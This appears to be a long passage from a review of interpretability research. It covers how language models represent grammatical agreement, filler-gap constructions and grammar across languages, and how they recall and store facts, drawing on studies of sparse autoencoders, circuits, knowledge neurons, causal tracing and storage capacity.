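In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) reached the same conclusion using sparse autoencoders. They looked for features whose values differ between prompts such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They then swapped one feature's value between the two prompts and measured how far the model's preference shifted between singular and plural verbs, across 367 pairs of verb forms. They mainly studied Pythia-70M, which has six layers and 70 million weights. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they examined only the features of the starting vectors, before any layer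 has run.

Nearly all the noun features that mattered were plural features. Llama had one dominant plural feature, and removing it from plural subjects closed 33 to 88 percent of the gap to the singular prompts, depending on the sentence structure. Adding it to singular subjects closed 67 to 96 percent of the gap to the plural prompts. Gemma also had one dominant feature, but removing it worked much better than adding it. Pythia-70M represented the plural with several features that also depended on meaning. One was strongest for people and occupations, another for concrete objects, and a third for words related to art, religion and learning. The larger models thus appear to have a more general representation of "plural", although the small model's autoencoder may have split one feature into several.

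A sparse autoencoder tends to produce features that are either zero or positive, which could exaggerate the asymmetry between singular and plural. But the asymmetry also appears in Pythia-1B's neurons without an autoencoder.

Singular is also the default for the verb. When the next word should be a verb, Pythia-70M activates a feature that makes "is", "has", "does" and other singular forms more likely. A plural subject leads to a plural verb mainly by suppressing this feature. Other features directly promote plural verbs, but they contribute less.

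### Why other nouns interfere

The first detailed feature-level account of agreement also came from Pythia-70M. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) treated every autoencoder feature as a possible part of the circuit, along with the error the autoencoder leaves behind. Patching each one separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients:

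IE(a) ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a(patched) − a(clean))

Here m is the model's preference for one verb form over the other, and a is the feature's activation. The formula multiplies the change in a by how sensitive m is to small changes in a. Marks and colleagues kept the features with large effects and estimated the connections between them in a similar way.

Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Arora and colleagues later showed that much of this difference came from measuring neurons after their outputs had mixed.

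Marks and colleagues found two pathways for prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like". Both begin with features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. In one pathway, these features promote matching verbs in general. In the other, features that detect the boundary of a phrase or clause help carry the subject's number to the end of the relative clause, just before the main verb. This relative-clause circuit overlapped heavily with the one for prepositional phrases, so the model handles the two structures in much the same way. However, the version they labelled by hand had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

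Solinsky and Pakhomov describe the routes more precisely. In "The man that the dogs", the next verb belongs to "dogs", which is already the last word, so the information that the subject is plural does not need to move. If other words come between subject and verb, attention can copy this information directly from the subject to the last word before the verb, or first to the word right after the subject and from there to the last word.

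The two-step route causes many of the model's agreement errors. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister". But the plural signal from "lawyers" can spread to later words, including "minister", and favour a plural verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov deleted the plural signal from the last word, much of the interference disappeared. "The lawyer that the ministers" causes less interference because a singular noun has no comparably strong signal to spread.

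None of these circuits explains the most syntactic step in agreement, which is why a head copies number from "keys" rather than "cabinet". Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for the features responsible by ablating each feature in the vector that determines where one important head in Pythia-70M attends. Ablation weakened the transfer of the plural by more than half for about 11.0 percent of the features, but also for 11.6 percent of random directions. The features therefore did not help explain why the head attends to one noun over the other.

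### The circuit keeps changing after the model has learned agreement

Yao and colleagues also examined checkpoints saved during training. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, Pythia-1B already chose the right verb for both members of a pair 99 percent of the time, and two attention heads in layer 15 then carried the grammatical number. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important, and many of the neurons that had fed the old route gradually shifted to the new one. Final accuracy was lower, at 94.8 percent, and the errors occurred where the noun nearer the verb differed in number from the subject.

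Ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M showed similar changes. None had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end. Most needed fewer neurons at the subject as training went on, but in two runs the number jumped back up when training became unstable. A model's mechanism can therefore change while its behaviour stays the same, so a circuit found at one stage of training may not describe the same model later.

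### Units for 67 rules of grammar

Circuits take a lot of work to trace, so most researchers who want to compare many rules use a coarser method. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, adapted one from neuroscience, where researchers find brain areas for language by comparing responses to sentences and to lists of non-words. They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using all 67 phenomena in the BLiMP test, each with 1,000 minimal pairs. For each phenomenon, they:

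1. ran the model on both sentences of every pair and recorded the absolute activation of every unit in the residual stream at the last token
2. compared the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error
3. kept the 1 percent of units with the highest t values

To check whether these units were consistent, the researchers split the pairs in half and repeated the search on each half. Averaged over the models, the two resulting sets shared between 63 and 95 percent of their units, depending on the phenomenon. In a control where the researchers randomly labelled grammatical sentences as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the sets shared about 1 percent, as two random sets would.

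They then used half of the pairs to locate the units, set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points for random units. The drop was 20.91 points in Gemma 3 4B and 12.72 in Mistral 7B, but only 0.76 in DeepSeek 7B. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average would be 3.9 points. Zeroing the units also did not reduce accuracy more for phenomena whose units were more consistent. At least in DeepSeek, the units reliably distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but removing them barely affects the model's ability to do so.

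Next, Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the units for different phenomena. The overlap ranged from 0.05 percent to 86 percent, and no unit belonged to the top 1 percent for all 67. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, served 52. Agreement stood out:

| Type of agreement | Example | Average overlap between phenomena of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | "those horses", not "that horses" | 69 percent |
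| Subject and verb | "the keys are", not "the keys is" | 40 percent |
| Pronoun and the noun it refers to | "the girl saw herself", not "himself" | 23 percent |

Different types of agreement shared 15 to 23 percent of their units, while agreement and non-agreement phenomena shared only 6 to 8 percent. This suggests that models use some of the same mechanisms for different types of agreement. In another control, however, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13 percent, just below the range for different types of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general.

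The choice of units is a further limitation. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so two rules could share a direction that spreads over far more than 1 percent of the units. The overlap figures also don't show whether the shared units cause the model's behaviour, because the researchers did not ablate them separately from the rest.

### Questions, relative clauses and other gaps

In "What did she buy?", "what" is the object of "buy" even though it comes at the start of the sentence. Linguists call "what" a filler and the empty place after "buy" a gap. Relative clauses ("the book that she bought") and clefts ("It was the book that she bought") also have a filler and a gap. Most theories of syntax treat these constructions as variants of one phenomenon. If a model also treats them that way, a mechanism it uses for one should work in the others.

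Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this on seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. One pair of prompts was "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". The first has a filler, so the sentence can end there. The second still needs an object, such as "him". Let s be a hidden state from the first prompt and b the corresponding state from the second. Distributed alignment search, the method Yao and colleagues later used on the agreement head, learns a direction a of length 1 and replaces b with

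b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

This gives b the same value as s along the direction a and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. Training adjusts a until the model ends the second sentence as if it had a filler. Boguraev and colleagues trained the direction on some constructions and tested it on others.

The effect transferred well to constructions outside the training set. In single-clause sentences, it was significantly larger on those constructions than on two controls at every word position. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used verbs that do or don't take an object, which require the same next words as the filler-gap sentences but involve no filler. The transfer therefore can't come only from a direction that makes a full stop more likely.

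However, the strength of the transfer varied, even within one construction, where it was weaker between "who" and "what" although grammar treats the two alike here. Common constructions tended to transfer well to others, and rare ones tended to benefit from this transfer. Boguraev and colleagues conclude that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for similar rare ones. Relative clauses are the most common of the seven constructions but transferred poorly, perhaps because they differ grammatically from the rest in several ways. A direction learned on single clauses also worked poorly in the middle of sentences where the gap is in a second clause, as in "who the man said that the boy liked", and recovered only at the verb before the gap.

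Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, raised two objections to this method. Different attention heads can produce similar hidden states in the residual stream, so this similarity doesn't prove the mechanism is the same. A trained direction may also fit the vocabulary and sentence templates of its training set. When Kumon and Yanaka tested such directions on new words and templates, the results did not hold.

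They therefore patched individual heads and MLP layers, which involves no training. The results supported the original conclusion. In Pythia-1B, the same three heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried information about the filler to the verb in all seven constructions. The pattern was the same with new vocabulary and templates. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a set of heads shared across constructions. A construction's frequency affected how quickly the mechanism formed. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts such as "Who the man liked was", and by training step 4,000 the effect of patching them was close to its final level. Pseudo-clefts had not reached that point by step 10,000, but eventually relied on the same heads.

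Kumon and Yanaka also multiplied the output of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5. With factors above 1, accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap sentences rose or stayed the same. Accuracy on agreement also rose, but only when a phrase or clause comes between the subject and the verb. A different head carries number in the same model, so these three may help with long-distance links more generally.

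Constructions in the same family don't always share a mechanism. Words such as "any" and "ever" usually need a context such as a negation, a question or a condition. "No student has ever left" is fine, but "The student has ever left" is not. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight such contexts and found no common set of components. With "no", the information reached the end of the prompt in earlier layers, and conditionals and superlatives depended on different heads and MLP layers. They suggest that these contexts have less in common because the rule depends on meaning as well as syntax. Amplifying the three filler-gap heads still raised accuracy on BLiMP's sentences with such words and on its quantifier sentences, so those heads may help here too without being part of a mechanism common to all eight contexts. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found almost no shared units among BLiMP's quantifier phenomena,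 or among its irregular-form phenomena.

### Grammar across languages

A model trained on several languages could learn "plural" separately for each one or use a common representation. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and found features for number, gender and tense that many languages share. When they ablated only the multilingual features, the accuracy of classifiers that read these properties fell to near chance in every language tested. This shows where the information is, but not that the model uses it, so they also changed the features during translation, which altered the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

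Even a model as small as Pythia-70M seems to share some verb features across languages. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that its main plural feature also raises the model's scores for the plural verbs "são" ("are") in Portuguese, "sont" ("are") in French and "hanno" ("have") in Italian.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found much less sharing between languages. In Gemma, the units for agreement overlapped by 10 percent between English and Russian and by 2 percent between English and Chinese. But their method selects units that distinguish correct from incorrect sentences, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features that represent number or gender themselves. A model could represent "plural" the same way in two languages and still respond differently to errors in each. The Chinese test also covers different rules, such as the match between a noun and its classifier, a word that Chinese requires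 between a numeral and a noun.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested the same rule, subject-verb number agreement, in 57 languages. Across 1,586 pairs of languages, those with more similar syntax shared more units. In a wider set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from none, for pairs such as Tamil and Breton, to 72 percent for Czech and Serbo-Croatian. Closely related languages also share vocabulary and word endings, so syntax may not be the only cause.

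The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that middle layers do much of the processing shared between languages, while other components handle the words and forms of a particular language. It cites evidence that larger models share more of their circuitry between languages, and that some models start with separate representations for each language and merge them during training.

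### Abstract rules or frequent word patterns

The strongest reason to doubt that models learn rules comes from experiments on single neurons. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how BERT chooses between "this", "that", "these" and "those". They scored each neuron by how much the probability of the correct word would fall if the neuron's activation went to zero. One neuron had a notably high score for the singular words, and another did for the plural words.

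Silencing the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, along with other plural words that had not been used to find the neuron, such as "two", "both" and "several". It made most singular words more likely. These effects fit a representation of grammatical number, but silencing the neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word occurs more often with plural nouns, though grammar also allows it with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together.

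Silencing the neurons also rarely changed the model's choice. Accuracy on the four words fell from 100 to 94.8 percent, the largest drop in any of Niu and colleagues' determiner tests. They argue that information is concentrated in these neurons, but that the rest of the network determines the final choice.

They found a similar limit when they used ROME, a method for rewriting one association in a model's weights, to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is". The change carried over to "The authors near the dancers" but not to "The pilots near the taxi drivers". An edit to a rule of agreement should have affected both subjects. However, ROME changes what a model associates with one particular subject, so the result is better evidence of how ROME works than of whether the model has a general rule.

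The failure to change BERT's choice is also weaker evidence against a rule than it seems, because if many neurons help determine number, silencing one should shift the probabilities without reversing the decision. When Yao and colleagues changed 18 neurons and an attention head together in Pythia-1B, the model's average preference reversed. The same circuit worked across several sentence structures and with new nouns and verbs, which is hard to explain by familiar word combinations alone.

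But models still have to learn which words are singular or plural, and they do so partly word by word. Pythia has separate tokens for "go" and "goes", and the token numbers don't show that they are forms of one verb. The model has to learn such pairs from examples, and it makes more mistakes with rare or unlikely verbs. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70M gave the incorrect "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" only 0.00005. It makes few such mistakes with likely verbs. The evidence therefore fits a general mechanism for passing number from subject to verb, whose reliability depends on how well the model has learned both words.

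## How a model recalls a single fact

A model has to learn most facts one by one, whereas a grammatical rule such as agreement covers thousands of nouns. For example, a model should complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". Researchers split such a fact into a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an attribute (German). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the attribute has to come from the model's weights.

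Most of the standard account of how this works dates from 2022 and 2023. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise it and use this prompt as their example:

1. In the early layers, attention heads copy information from "Angela" to "Merkel", so that the hidden state at the last token of the name represents the whole person.
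2. MLP layers at that token add attributes of the person, such as her language, country and profession. Researchers call this enrichment.
3. Attention heads copy information about the relation to the final token, "is".
4. In later layers, attention heads at the final token read the enriched state at "Merkel" and write "German" into the stream.

If the prompt were "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the state at "Merkel" would depend only on the words up to that point, so the model would have to add her attributes to that state without using the later words that specify which one is needed.

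### Evidence for the stages

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tests stages 2 to 4 in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). For each model, it uses about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

Researchers traced the flow of information by stopping the final token from attending to chosen earlier tokens across several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final token before information about the subject, and this order was the same for different word orders.

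To test whether a model enriches its representation of a subject with related information, researchers applied the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into a ranking of tokens, at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, the results included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose to nearly 50 percent in the upper layers, compared with 4.1 percent for the average of the subject's starting vectors. Zeroing the MLP outputs at that token over ten early layers reduced the share by about 88 percent, while zeroing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent.

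The measure counts related words as well as facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

For the last stage, Geva and colleagues checked whether any single layer's output at the final token ranked the model's answer first. In GPT-2 XL, an attention output did so for 68.2 percent of prompts and an MLP output for 31.3 percent. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the share for attention to 30.2 percent. In the subject's hidden state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the attention heads do more than copy the most prominent word. In 30 percent of these cases, a head's weights mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Some factual associations therefore seem to be stored in the attention weights as well as in the MLP layers.

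Hochman and colleagues confirmed part of this account in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They copied the subject's hidden state at one layer into every higher layer, which prevented any further processing of the subject. For most facts, the models still answered correctly when the copying started from an early-to-middle layer, so the attribute was already available there. They also found that several different sets of layers can often produce the same attribute.

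The role of the MLP layers may differ between models. The 2025 study *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* confirms that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models, but finds that factual recall in Qwen-type models depends more on attention.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

How could an MLP layer add "German" to the state at "Merkel"? Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an answer based on the layer's formula. Leaving out constant terms, the output for a hidden state x is

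MLP(x) = Σ f(x · k(i)) v(i)

The sum runs over the layer's neurons. The key k(i) is the list of weights that neuron i applies to the stream, and the value v(i) is the vector it adds to the stream. The function f turns negative numbers into zero or something close to zero. So each neuron detects a pattern and adds its vector in proportion to how well the input matches.

Suppose the state at "Merkel" contains an "Angela" feature and a "Merkel" feature, each with strength 1. A neuron adds the two strengths and subtracts 1.5. The result is 0.5 for Angela Merkel. For anyone who shares only one of her names, it is −0.5, which f sets to zero. If the neuron's value vector points towards "German", "chancellor" and "Berlin", the layer adds half of that vector to the stream for Angela Merkel. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes the same steps for Michael Jordan and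 basketball. Beckmann adds that the mechanism doesn't need a separate neuron for each person, because the weights can link directions that are spread over many neurons.

To find out what real keys detect, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. The patterns in lower layers were often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", while those in upper layers were more often a shared topic, such as television shows.

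The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value vector into a ranking of next words and compared the top word with the word that came after the passage activating the neuron most strongly. The two matched for at most 3.5 percent of neurons in the upper layers and almost never in the lower ones. The upper-layer rate is still far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. The conversion also has the same weakness in early layers as the logit lens.

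A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, no single neuron had the same top word as the layer, so a layer's contribution usually comes from many neurons together. Later work still uses the key-value formula, including *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), whose title is its main conclusion.

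### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT. They used prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and gave each neuron a score:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫ P′(αw̄) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is set to w, P′ is its derivative, and w̄ is the neuron's normal activation. The formula adds up small changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. For a single neuron, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is the probability lost by silencing the neuron. Gradients let researchers estimate this without silencing every neuron separately.

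Some high-scoring neurons might respond to the wording of a prompt instead of the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore scored neurons on several phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. But the researchers had adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between 2 and 5, so we can't infer from this number how many neurons a fact needs.

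Silencing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. Changing neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The drop from silencing is partly expected, because the score used to choose a fact's neurons favors those whose removal lowers the probability.

A more independent test used text from web pages. The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned just the subject, with a random word blanked out. However, only the first set required the model to predict the answer. The neurons may therefore respond whenever the model is about to predict "Dublin", whatever the reason, which would also explain why most of them are close to the output.

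*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) applied the idea to larger decoders and found the neurons in the middle and final layers. It used questions that require two facts, such as who chairs the company that makes a certain car. In Llama 3 8B, silencing the neurons for both facts turned 92 percent of the correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 4 percent for random neurons. In Llama 2 7B, the figures were 64 and 26 percent, so silencing random neurons also did considerable damage.

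### Causal tracing

The search for knowledge neurons covered only MLP layers, so it can't show whether MLP layers matter more than attention. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, compared the two with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. In the running example, they would add noise to the starting vectors of "Angela Merkel", making "German" less likely, then restore one hidden state at a time to its value from the normal run. The more the probability of "German" recovers, the more that state matters.

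Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state could bring back almost half of this:

| Restored at the last token of the subject | Largest average recovery, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hidden state (layer 15) | 8.7 |
| MLP output | 6.6 |
| Attention output | 1.6 |

The last layers at the final token also had a strong effect, mostly through attention. This was expected, since the answer has to end up there. The new finding was that the middle layers matter at the end of the subject's name.

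But a restored state at "Merkel" might help only because it identifies the subject for later layers, even if it doesn't contain "German". Meng and colleagues therefore restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at the same token at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values didn't produce this difference. This suggests that the middle MLP layers turn information about who the subject is into information that later layers can use to answer.

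Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that each middle MLP layer recalls some properties of the subject, that these add up in the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the final token. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, and tested this by writing new facts into a single layer with rank-one edits.

The exact numbers depend on the noise. Zhang and Nanda found that replacing the subject with a similar name produces a much lower peak in the same model. There is stronger evidence that early-to-middle layers matter at the subject, because the attention-blocking experiments and Hochman and colleagues' work on newer models support this using other methods.

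### Reading many relations with a linear map

Once the subject's state contains the attribute, the model still has to extract it. This computation runs through many nonlinear layers, but its overall effect may be simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear map per relation can replace the computation.

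Let s be the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, and F(s) the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the answer. Near a known example s₀, calculus gives

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J (s − s₀)

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F at s₀. Hernandez and colleagues computed this for eight subjects of a relation, such as eight people and the instruments they play, and averaged the results:

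F(s) ≈ βWs + b

W is the average of the Jacobians, and b is the average of F(s₀) − Js₀. The factor β, which was 2.25 for one set of tests in GPT-J, corrects for the map's tendency to underestimate how much the output changes. The map isn't trained on labelled answers, so it can't learn the relation from them, as a probe might.

They tested 47 relations on GPT-J, counting only facts the model gets right. For almost half of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model for more than 60 percent of subjects. It did much worse when applied to the starting vectors, before enrichment. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6 percent of the time, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies.

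The map can also be inverted to change the model's answer from o to o′. The researchers added W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the subject's hidden state, using an approximate inverse of W. For many relations, this changed the answer about as reliably as inserting the hidden state of a subject with the desired attribute. The directions the map uses therefore affect the model's predictions.

The map can reveal facts missing from the model's output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote a falsehood such as "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice and had the model complete a third copy. The model's top prediction was the right answer only 2 percent of the time, but the map ranked the right answer first 54 percent of the time when applied to the last mention of the subject.

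Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that the method's success also varies widely between relations in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The linear map matched the model for 87.5 percent of countries and their capitals but for only 7.5 percent of people and their fathers. To predict how well the map would work for each relation, they built a readout from the neutral prompt "… is known for", without using the relation or its answers. The higher this readout ranked a relation's answers, the better the map tended to work, with a rank correlation of 0.74 over 28 relations.

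A linear map therefore seems to work best when the subject strongly evokes the attribute. A map can also succeed on a person's gender, which the name does not strongly evoke, because there are only two answers. Some high scores overstate a map's success because many answers share a first token. When the model was asked for a person's university, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

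### Several mechanisms add up to the answer

In the standard account, the relation tells the attention heads which attribute to extract. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that the relation also contributes to the answer directly. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations in Pythia-2.8B, and split each head's effect on the output by the tokens it draws on. Four kinds of component raised the score of the right answer:

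- Subject heads read mainly the subject and promote its attributes.
- Relation heads read mainly the relation and promote many possible answers to it, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers at the final token, like relation heads, promote many possible answers.

With invented scores, the running example might look like this:

| Word | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
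|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| chancellor | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| French | 0 | 3 | 3 |

"German" leads both alternatives only in the total. Because the softmax is exponential, its lead of 3 makes it about 20 times as probable as either alternative.

The model's rankings show both influences. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top three of the words checked were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". "Belgium" fits only the relation, and "Paris" fits only the subject. Some subject heads also promote attributes other than the one requested. One promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

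This mechanism may partly explain the reversal curse, the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". Training on "A is B" teaches the model to enrich its representation of A with B and then extract B, but neither step gives it a way to get from B to A.

Chughtai and colleagues saw similar heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, for two relations. They did not measure how much each mechanism matters, and the boundary between mixed heads and the others is somewhat arbitrary. Most of their prompts concern common categories such as sports and countries, where a push towards all possible answers is easy to detect. Such a push would help less with a relation such as "father", which has a different answer for almost every subject.

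### How many facts fit into a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models can store by training them on invented biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus a work city determined by the employer. Because the facts were random, the models could not guess them, and the researchers could calculate how much information the facts contained. A choice among D equally likely options takes log₂ D bits, so one of 300 universities takes 8.2 bits. The five random attributes together take about 47 bits per person.

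After enough training on biographies of invented people, GPT-2-style models of many sizes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of roughly 4 million of these people. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. In related experiments, models trained on such biographies could also answer questions about the facts in them, so they had done more than memorise the text word for word.

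The capacity depends on training:

- The models needed to see each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter.
- Storing each parameter in 8 bits after training cost nothing, but storing it in 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits.
- When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

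With 1,000 exposures, models without any MLP layers also came close to storing 2 bits per parameter. Attention weights can therefore store facts about as efficiently as MLP weights, so the importance of MLP layers in recall must come from how ordinary models learn.

Estimates of the number of bits stored per parameter vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites both the 2-bit figure and a 2025 estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models, and uses a range of 2 to 4.

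These are measurements, and they don't explain how an MLP layer could store facts so densely. In July 2026, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, showed how to write down the weights of such a layer directly, without training. Their starting point is an old idea called a Hebbian memory. Give each fact a key vector k(i) for the subject and a value vector v(i) for the answer, and let the output for an input z be

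H(z) = Σ (k(i) · z) v(i)

If the keys have length 1 and z is the key for Angela Merkel, the output contains her value with weight 1, plus every other value weighted by how similar its key is to hers. With many facts, this interference obscures the answer.

Garcia and colleagues reduce it by squaring the similarities, so that an overlap of 0.3 counts for only 0.09. An MLP layer can approximate this by multiplying two random projections of its input, as in

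MLP(x) = B (Ax ⊙ Gx)

where A and G are random matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and B holds the stored values. The gap between the score of the right answer and that of any wrong one is then at least about

1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

for F facts, m neurons and d-dimensional vectors, if the vectors point in evenly spread directions. C is a constant. The number of weights W is proportional to m times d, so the number of facts can grow in proportion to W / log W. No design can grow faster if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, because specifying one of F answers for each of F facts takes F log₂ F bits.

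In tests, the best version of this design needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction to store the same number of facts. It also worked inside small transformers on an artificial recall task, where the layer had to separate right answers from wrong ones by more than a bare margin because attention passes it a slightly noisy version of the key. The work proves that MLP layers can store facts this efficiently, but trained models may store them differently.

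High capacity is hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact has its own neurons. A neuron in the BERT model that Dai and colleagues studied has 768 weights for reading and 768 for writing. At 2 bits per weight, it can store about 3,000 bits. Picking one language out of 64 takes only 6 bits. A model that reserved neurons for single facts would waste nearly all its capacity, so a model close to its capacity limit has to use each neuron for many facts.

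## Whether a fact is stored in one place

Even if every neuron helps with many facts, each fact could still be stored in one place, such as a particular combination of neurons in one layer. Researchers can test this. If the fact that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German were stored this way, the model would need that layer to answer "German", the same components would supply the answer however the question was phrased, and removing them would remove the fact. The results mostly count against storage in one place, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

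### The fewest layers that yield the answer

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers have to process "Angela Merkel" before a model can name her mother tongue. They looked for a minimal attribute-computation path, a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer and that stops working if any layer is left out. Their method has three operations:

1. Lock: copy the subject's hidden states from one layer into all higher layers, the test described earlier. The attribute is ready at the lowest layer where the model still answers "German", which is layer 9 in their example.
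2. Isolate: run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is" and store the hidden states for "Bill Gates". Then run the Merkel prompt through a chosen path. The first layer on the path receives Merkel's starting vectors, and each later one receives the output of the path layer before it. The layers in between receive Gates's states. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers.
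3. Search: from the starting vectors, jump to the highest layer that still gives "German", and repeat from there until the attribute is ready. In the example, jumping to layer 5 gave "English", so the search chose layer 4 and then jumped to layer 8.

For each model, they ran this on 2,000 prompts that the model completed correctly. To find a second path, they repeated the search without limiting where the path could end.

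| Average or share of prompts | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the attribute is ready | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the path, counting the starting vectors as one layer | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33 percent | 79 percent |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80 percent | 83 percent |
| Layer at which the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
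| Length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The models therefore process the subject in several layers before they can answer. In Llama, the main path skips only 0.7 layers on average, so it consists of nearly all the early layers. The second paths are longer and skip more layers, 6.5 in Llama and 10.4 in Qwen.

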